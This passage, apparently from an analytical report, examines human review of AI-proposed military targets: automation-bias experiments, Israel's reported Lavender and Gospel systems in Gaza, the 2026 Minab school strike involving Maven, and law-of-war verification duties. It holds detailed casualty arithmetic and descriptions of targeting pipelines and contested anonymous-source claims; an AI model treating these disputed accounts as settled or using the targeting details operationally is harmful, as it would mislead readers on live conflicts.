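Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost as often as the public, who did so in 45.1 per cent. Both figures are probably much too high. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 516 cadet trials, and there would have been only about 524 before any filtering, given 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. They therefore appear to have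 included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as rejecting correct advice.

The results are still mildly encouraging about training. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and accuracy in the practice rounds. But cadets are students, and this group was much better at the task than the public. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to chance.

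The experiment was also easier than real review because participants had to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's, whereas Maven's users often see the AI's answer first. Joe O'Callaghan, who directs AI work at the NGA, told Manson that even commanders who deny using AI turn out to be looking at its output on their screens. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-judged trust, but it looks worse for the cadets than that, because a reassuring description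 was enough to change their minds. Reviewers who hear that a targeting system has passed extensive tests should therefore also see its error rates.

Evidence on automation bias from other fields is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, the participants were experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the bias of professionals who care about the outcome. But a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes while its users catch a smaller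 share of them.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" shouldn't reassure anyone by itself. It cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was already better than people. A pair can do worse than its better member and still beat an unaided person, but the finding means nobody should assume, without testing, that a reviewer improves a system. No published experiment seems to have tested soldiers who review targets from a language model's summary.

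### What a reviewer needs to catch errors

Marijan asks militaries to give reviewers training, time, authority and institutional support, and to keep records that outsiders can examine. The experiments suggest that reviewers also need evidence the software hasn't used, and they can't learn from their mistakes unless someone points them out. An inspector could check for each condition as follows.

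| Condition | Sign that it is present | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Reviewers regularly open sources that the software didn't use | Reviewers see only the software's summary |
| Time | Doubtful targets take longer than obvious ones | Checks get shorter as the queue grows |
| Competence | Reviewers catch most planted errors and know the model's usual mistakes | Planted errors get through |
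| Authority to refuse | Refusals usually stand, and careers don't suffer | Superiors routinely overrule refusals, or nobody refuses |
| Feedback | Reviewers learn what their past approvals hit | Damage assessments never reach them |

The rejection rate is the easiest of these measures to publish, but it means little by itself. The hypothetical list of 27,800 suspected fighters included 9,800 civilians. If reviewers rejected 2 per cent of the names, they would remove at most 556 civilians and leave at least 9,244 on the list. If only 1 per cent of the names were wrong, rejecting 2 per cent could remove every error. A government that publishes a rejection rate should therefore also publish an estimate of the list's precision.

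Trainers can test reviewers better by adding false targets to the queue, with a block that prevents any strike on them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted errors, the rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The test also has to include valid targets, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. The planted errors must be rare and look ordinary, or reviewers will be careful only during tests. No allied military appears to publish how often its reviewers catch planted errors or wrongly reject valid targets.

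### Compared with people working alone

People also made terrible targeting mistakes without this software. An American drone strike killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul, and Maven had no part in it. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on the delay in putting AI on drone feeds. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

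It can be, as the special operators in Somalia who disconnected the early software knew. But the Maven team's argument should be taken seriously, because a review process that misses a tenth of the errors may still be better than what it replaced. In Kabul, software might have spotted people the crew overlooked, but it's much less clear that it could have determined whether the man they were following was a terrorist.

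A fair comparison needs both the error rate and the total number of errors. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 100 targets a day and gets five wrong. With AI it strikes 1,000 a day, and the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Each strike is less likely to be wrong, but the number of wrong strikes rises to 20 a day. The error rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent to keep that number at five.

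A defender could answer that the faster force finishes sooner. If the number of targets is fixed, it therefore makes fewer mistakes overall. In a war that requires 10,000 strikes, the slow force needs 100 days and makes 500 mistakes, while the fast one needs ten days and makes 200. But if the fast force keeps finding new targets, it will have made 500 mistakes by day 25. Manson told Bateman that people who start a short war often end up with a medium or long one.

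Militaries could compare the error rates without waiting for a war. They could give old target folders for which they now know the truth to two teams, one with the software and one without it, allow both the same time, and count each team's wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

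## What does the record of Israel's target lists in Gaza show?

The fullest public account of officers reviewing targets proposed by software comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. It relies mostly on Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israeli military denies their central claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully test those claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. If the officers are right, a person approved every strike, but commanders had already determined most of the outcome by setting a few general rules.

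### Buildings, people and homes

The reports describe three separate systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* lists drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements among the system's inputs. The system outputs the location of a possible militant position, which goes to a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. The military created the directorate to build up a bank of targets before a war.

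The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe the Gospel as a research aid that suggests objects worth an analyst's attention. They say the analyst must examine each object independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it as a target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Journalists describe people in similar roles but doubt how much they contributed. Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) quotes a finding that the Gospel can generate targets "almost automatically".

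Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said the system produced 100 targets in one day of the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with an earlier rate of 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) converts this into an annual increase of 72,900 per cent, but cautions that the figures count proposed targets, not strikes. The percentage is also misleading because it assumes that the output of one day in a short operation would continue all year.

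+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reports that the Lavender system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It uses information from mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the model the records of people whom the military already considers militants, along with the unlabelled records of everyone else. The model learns which features are typical of the first group and rates the others by how closely they resemble it.

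A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded the signals intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians who have fled their homes may also change phones and move often. The training data also contain no group of confirmed civilians, so developers can't use the data to measure how often the model mistakes civilians for militants.

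Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. The name can then go into "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly tracks the person's phone and alerts a targeting officer when the person seems to be at home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. It warned that phone location isn't accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular building.

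Human Rights Watch has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, but it accepts that none of the three tools is an autonomous weapon. Most national promises about such weapons would therefore not apply to these tools.

### Six officers and a denial

The April 2024 investigation relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. It identifies some by letters, such as A. and B., and the number of officers behind each claim varies. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian.

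| Claim | Who made it | The IDF's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rated people by their likeness to known militants | A Unit 8200 officer in a 2023 lecture, and the unnamed officers | No AI system identifies operatives or predicts who is one | Documented for a tool first used in 2021, disputed for Lavender |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | Lavender is a database, not a list of people eligible for attack | Unnamed sources, disputed |
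| Review took about 20 seconds and checked only that the target was male | B. for the time, several officers for the check | An analyst must examine every target independently | Unnamed sources, disputed |
| The military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative | Two officers | Staff assess each strike individually | Unnamed sources, disputed |
| "Where's Daddy?" signalled when a marked person was home | Several officers | The IDF's published account doesn't mention the tool | Function confirmed by Human Rights Watch, use in particular strikes unconfirmed |
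| Junior targets got only unguided bombs | Three officers | The clear majority of munitions used are precision-guided | Unnamed sources; both statements could be true |

The first claim is the best supported because its evidence doesn't depend on unnamed witnesses. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, although people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another program built on the same technology.

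In its reply to the Guardian, however, the IDF said it doesn't use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the lecture. In a longer account, published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF makes the narrower claim that its tools don't select targets autonomously.

On other points, the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A procedure can require an independent examination even if the officer only listens for a male voice on a phone, and the military could still say that a human had approved the target. The dispute over civilian deaths is more direct, since a fixed number for all junior operatives is the kind of blanket assessment the IDF says it doesn't make.

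The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One source quoted by Longreads said "we know exactly" how much collateral damage there is in every home, but B. said that in the first week nobody really counted the people in a house, because it was impossible to tell who was there.

The timing is also unclear. According to the investigation, officers got permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and another said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of names a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The officers may have worked in different places and seen different parts of the campaign, so the differences don't discredit them, but they make it impossible to calculate how many of the 37,000 the military struck.

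### What the 90 per cent figure measured

Before they permitted automatic use, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. This figure estimates the list's precision, because the sample came from the flagged people. In that respect, it is more useful than the published figures for Maven.

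A 10 per cent error rate in a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked.

The real number of errors could well be higher. The total peaked at 37,000, and B. said it changed with the threshold. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. A sample from a stricter list can't give the error rate of a looser one.

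The result also depends on what counts as affiliation. A source who worked with the data science team said Lavender's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. They also had to rely on the military's own intelligence, which might contain some of the same mistakes as Lavender's output.

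Even a correct score can lead to the wrong man. B. said most mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Checking for a male voice would reveal that the target's wife had his phone, but not that his brother did. The 90 per cent figure also doesn't cover anyone else in the house.

### What commanders chose

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, the 2023 +972 Magazine investigation that reported on the Gospel, attributed the destruction to AI and to decisions to widen permission to bomb non-military targets and loosen limits on civilian casualties. The later testimony makes it easier to separate the software's role from the role of such decisions.

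According to the six officers, the military had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and staff could build the case against each by hand. After 7 October, it chose to make every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank. Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior members, so the new policy created the need for Lavender. But the policy would have been difficult to carry out without such software, so its effects can't be completely separated from the software's.

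B. said they also lowered the score threshold for attacks on days without enough targets, because superiors kept demanding more. If so, a man's chance of being on the list depended partly on how many other targets the military had left. Junior officers also had a lot of influence. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

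The officers also say that the army deliberately bombed people at home as a first option because they were easier to locate there. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, more than half of those killed in the first month, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families. This is consistent with systematic strikes on homes, but doesn't show which of those strikes hit targets proposed by Lavender. The IDF denies having had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that Hamas places its operatives and military assets among civilians, which the six officers partly confirm.

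B. said the limit on civilian deaths for a junior operative started at 15, fell to five after a week and later rose again. He said the limit of five made attacks very difficult because a whole family was often at home. Two officers said the military sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the usual American limit for a low-level commander had been zero.

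Any such limit applies to an estimate, which may come from software. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The figures matched ten-year-old census data, but Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the military had used them. If an estimate is too low, a strike can appear to be within the limit when it actually exceeds it.

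A made-up example shows how much these settings matter. Suppose software marks 1,000 men, 10 per cent of them wrongly. At home, 300 of the men are with four civilians each, 500 with ten and 200 with 18. Assume that the errors are spread evenly across the three groups, the estimates of civilians present are right and a strike kills everyone in the house.

| Setting | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
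| Limit of 20 civilians | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Limit of 15 | 800 | 6,280 |
| Limit of 5 | 300 | 1,230 |
| Limit of 20, with every wrong name removed | 900 | 8,820 |

Removing every wrong name reduces civilian deaths by 11 per cent, while lowering the limit from 20 to five reduces them by 88 per cent. The lower limit also spares 630 real militants, which a commander would have to weigh.

An officer approves every strike in all four cases. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. Even if the officer spent an hour on each name and made no mistakes, but checked only whether the man was a militant, the toll would still be 8,820. Changing the limit would reduce the toll far more than reviewing the names more carefully.

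### Evidence since the first reports

The IDF told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools have "minimised collateral damage". The IDF may mean that each strike did less harm than it would have without the tools, but it has published no data that would allow a comparison. According to The Jerusalem Post, the same Washington Post report revealed that senior officers had debated the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny, so the doubts were not confined to the six officers.

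In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) argues that the military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting when it could have used AI to refine its targeting. He writes that accurate software could reduce the risk to civilians if the threshold for identifying a target were high. He also takes the large number of targets struck in the first weeks as a sign that people weren't meaningfully in control. That inference is weaker, because the targeting directorate had prepared a bank of targets before the war.

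The reported limit allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior target, or up to 1,500 for 100 targets. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender with the international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, treats that maximum as a minimum. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview about the paper, he says that the settings for 100 junior targets meant at least 1,500 civilian deaths. If 5,000 strikes had each killed 15 people, the total would have been 75,000, more than the roughly 73,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry has counted in the whole war.

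Woodcock also cites a figure from the arms company Elbit Systems of 850,000 targets detected between October 2023 and the end of 2025. She concludes that the military may have targeted at least half of Gaza's population and infrastructure. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it includes detections in Lebanon, a sensor can detect the same vehicle many times, and a detection isn't a decision to strike.

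The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) reports that IDF officials consider the health ministry's total largely accurate and estimate that two to three civilians died for every fighter. Those figures imply about 49,000 to 55,000 civilian deaths. The estimate covers all fighting, so it doesn't show how many civilians died in strikes that software had proposed.

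In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story, and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses, four times as many as in 2024. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out, however, that the witnesses discuss different subjects and that the film offers no independent verification. Only one interviewee claims that planners expected 500 civilian deaths in a strike on one Hamas operative. Abraham replied that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material, and that the witnesses' identities and cases had been verified. Even so, the film doesn't independently confirm his earlier reporting.

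According to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. It also said that "human personnel only" selected and approved strikes. That statement does not address the Lavender allegations, because the officers in the 2024 investigation also said that a human approved each target, but complained that the approval added nothing.

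Witnesses would be more convincing if they gave their names, but they have strong reasons not to. The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* (2026) reports that military lawyers are considering legal action over the film and its sources. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has also announced plans for a law that could revoke the citizenship of people who "defame" Israeli soldiers.

Official investigations have apparently added little. Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a hostile summary of a later +972 article, reports that about 150 cases had been examined by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had been put on trial. It also relays a claim that the military recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after the software had marked them. If that is true, an auditor who relied on those records would find almost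 no wrong identifications, however many there were.

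## What does the 2026 war with Iran show?

As with Gaza, most of the public evidence about the war with Iran comes from anonymous insiders, here American officials who have leaked parts of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The leaks are mostly about the first-day strike on the school in the southern town of Minab.

### How many targets, and how much AI?

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CSIS estimates that the rate later settled at 300 to 500 a day. The Hill reported that the total had passed 10,000, and by the end of March it was about 11,000. These totals are consistent with the CSIS estimate, since 10,000 more targets over the 31 days of March is about 320 a day. 72news.ru's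 *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, gives 13,000 for the "first weeks", which probably includes part of April.

All of these figures count targets struck, and nobody has published how many of those targets were proposed by software. The Arms Control Association reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists to several minutes. In earlier wars, staff spent hours on this work, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's objectives.

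Palantir's chief technology officer has praised this speed, but after the school strike, a spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

### How the school became a target

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg says the work was finished slightly later, by 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

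The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of potential targets and gives each a "basic encyclopedia" number. Various agencies and commands must keep the intelligence under each number current, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting its target record, according to a July letter from 25 Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

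Before the war, analysts began to refresh old records but didn't finish. They started with mobile and higher-threat targets, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unchecked, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking, but two of CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored them for "expediency".

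Central Command wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. The Minab site was still classified as an IRGC facility when staff entered it into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the site's coordinates from outdated DIA data.

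The children were in class that Saturday, the first day of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and another on the school.

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school and how much time passed between strikes. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. But Jeremy Scahill, a reporter for the investigative outlet Drop Site News, says in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that witnesses told the outlet the explosions came in quick succession. A gap of 40 minutes might have given someone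 time to notice the mistake and stop the second missile.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. The physical evidence points to the United States, the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). Images of a separate, walled-off site seem to contradict his description. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that the school served the children of IRGC navy personnel and accused Iran of using them as human shields. Her claim about the pupils, even if true, doesn't explain why American records still listed the building as military.

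### The death toll

The US government hasn't confirmed any figure for the number of people killed.

| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Senators' letter of 13 July, citing reports | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | at least 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

CNN quotes Iranian state media as counting 168 children and 14 adults killed, but in March both Livingstone and The National (2026) gave 168 as the total death toll. Part of the disagreement may come from someone mistaking the total for the number of children.

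Zand also told Fox News in March that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed the death toll. Airwars has since spent months collecting the victims' names and ages from public sources, and the Associated Press used its records, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The best-supported figure now seems to be about 120 children killed, although the groups that arrived at it may have used some of the same lists.

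### Old records, bad software or too little time?

Former officials told Semafor that people had failed to update the records. This is the best explanation of how the school came to be on the list, because the record had been wrong for years before anyone entered it into Maven. Staff working from a paper copy of the same database would have sent the missiles to the same place. The failure to update the records doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake in 2026.

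Whether the software was at fault depends on what counts as a software failure. There is no public evidence that a vision model mistook the school for a barracks, since the military label came from the database. But Maven may have ranked the site highly without accounting for the age of its record, or failed to show users the warnings attached to it. Bloomberg's sources say some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality.

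Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the Minab record wasn't the only flawed one, though it doesn't prove that the company should have provided the feature earlier.

The leaks don't establish who, if anyone, saw a warning. If CNN's sources are right, the system warned commanders and they went ahead anyway, but if Bloomberg's are right, staff counted on a warning that Maven wasn't built to give. Both accounts could be true if the databases held warnings that Maven didn't display, or if senior commanders knew about the warnings but the people checking individual targets did not.

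The third explanation is that the pace of the campaign left no time to check. According to Bloomberg, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The 25 senators object that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Their objection is a good one, at least for fixed targets, because checking 1,000 sites against recent satellite images, at ten minutes each, would take 14 people one 12-hour day. The earlier reviewers also missed the error, even though they weren't preparing for the first day of a war.

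By 2026, much of the intelligence behind the first targets was reportedly more than ten years old. Analysts had good reason to update the records of mobile targets first, but they should also have prioritized very old records.

All three explanations probably apply. The school was probably put on the list because of a neglected record, and it stayed there because people rushed and trusted the software too much. The Pentagon hasn't released the evidence needed to judge how much each factor mattered.

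| Evidence | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Maven's log of how the site reached the first-day list | Whether an algorithm or a person recommended it |
| A copy of what reviewers saw on their screens | Whether Maven showed the record's age and any warnings |
| A list of every warning that commanders bypassed | Whether they considered the Minab site or waved through a whole batch |
| The time staff spent on each target | Whether they were too rushed to open a new image |
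| An audit of fixed targets from slower campaigns | Whether the same kind of error gets through without the rush |

Some of this evidence may not exist, since the military has said it can't tell whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If that applies to Minab, investigators may have to rely on people's memories for the first item in the table.

### Could the person approving the target have seen the error?

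Anyone who looked at a recent image and questioned whether the building was still military could probably have seen that something was wrong. A football pitch alone proves little, since soldiers play football too, but a pitch together with painted walls, play markings, a fence and a separate entrance should have prompted more questions. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that archived copies of the school's official website place it next to the IRGC compound.

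An officer who saw only the target record couldn't have spotted the error, however long they spent on it, unless an alert about the record's age had prompted them to order a new picture.

It's also unclear whether the list had a separate entry for the school building, though Bloomberg's account suggests that it did. If the building was instead one of several aim points within the naval base, an officer reviewing the entry could have correctly seen that most of the base was still in military use but missed that this building was not.

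Either way, people reviewed the list, and commanders approved the strikes. The leaks contain no sign that the software launched an attack by itself. The strike therefore appears to have met the Pentagon's promise of a human in the loop.

### The missing civilian-harm staff

The Biden administration built up the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. These teams map where civilians live and gather, assess whether civilians are likely to be present, and suggest ways to carry out a strike that endanger them less. About 200 people once worked on this, including some 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of ProPublica's reporting.

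Pete Hegseth began cutting this work soon after he became defense secretary in 2025. Bloomberg reports a cut of roughly 90 per cent across several teams, to fewer than 20 people, which fits ProPublica's figures. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The command later refilled a few of the posts, but it isn't clear whether it did so before the war. TribLive reports that Hegseth also fired the military services' most senior lawyers, but no public evidence connects their removal to the legal review of the Minab target.

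No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the school site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

The cuts are relevant because these teams looked for schools near targets and had reason to consult sources outside the target database, where the evidence was. But no one knows whether a full team would have saved the school. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets equally would have had 100 each, and Bloomberg's sources don't know whether their checks would have raised questions about the site. The team might have started with targets in towns, and the Minab base would have been an obvious candidate. The cuts removed a good chance of catching the error but didn't cause it, since the record had gone uncorrected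 even when the teams were fully staffed.

### Nine months of inquiries

The main facts came out quickly. In early March, US investigators already thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Within a week of it, analysts had completed the first two stages of their damage assessment, which also pointed to the United States.

In the third stage, analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The Pentagon had not asked the DIA to do this by early July, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace this stage, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at once. Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to its interviews with the service members involved, although commanders were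 still striking Iran and might have learned from the interviews.

That separate investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon hasn't named. In the same month, 46 senators called for a full inquiry and publication of its findings, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Warren, Van Hollen Lead 40+ Dem Senators to Press DoD* (2026). In a letter led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 120 House Democrats asked specifically about Maven, and whether a person reviews the output of any AI used in the campaign and, if so, at what point. Answering would require the Pentagon to say what the human did as well as whether one was in the loop.

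The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. Two months after Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearing its end, the 25 senators demanded the full report and an unclassified version for the public by 20 July. Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. On 24 July, Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the target list for years and who still had to approve the report.

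Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reports. What happened at Minab supports their argument, though more because of what the approvers didn't look at than because of the machine's speed.

A day later, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February. One was the school strike in Minab. The other scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission classified both as indiscriminate attacks. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

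The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding, saying the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In the remarks Zee News quotes, she didn't dispute the mission's account of how the school became a target.

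More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. A week later, Bloomberg reported that his advisers intended to hold the report back until at least after the November midterm elections. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. On 22 November, after the elections, The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon still hadn't given a cause for the strike. As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not published any results by early December.

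Congress may use the annual defence bill to force the release of the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so the House deadline would be easier to avoid than a fixed calendar date.

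## What does the law of war require of machine-proposed targets?

The law of war has no separate rules for targets that software proposes, so the people who plan or approve a strike have the same duties as if an analyst had drawn up the list. Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Australia, Ukraine and almost all NATO members, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not.

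Customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as law, still binds those three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in custom as well as in the Protocol. *Principle of precautions*, a page from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre that works with NATO, matches the Protocol's articles on precautions to a numbered list of customary rules. An American officer and a British one therefore have much the same duty to check a target, though their governments disagree on some details.

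### Checking the warehouse

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty depends on what else the staff could have done. If Maven flags the warehouse with a confidence score of 94 per cent and the staff have three weeks, they can order a new image and check how precisely the intercepted phone was located. An officer who approves the strike on the score alone hasn't done everything feasible, even if there are drones inside. If the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, the staff may have time for only one look at the video, and the strike could be lawful even if it turns out to be a mistake.

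Better software can make this duty stricter. *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 analysis by Shoker and Dorsey for the law blog Opinio Juris, argues that technology can raise the standard for judging an attack by making more precautions feasible. It cites the Pentagon's statement that its civilian-protection centre developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate such data by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. No outsider has confirmed this, and a faster check isn't necessarily a better one. But if the claim is true, a check that used to take 100 minutes now takes three, and a commander can hardly say there was no time for it.

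A drawback of this argument is that a force could claim the check wasn't feasible because it had never connected its databases. A court would presumably ask how hard it would have been to connect them.

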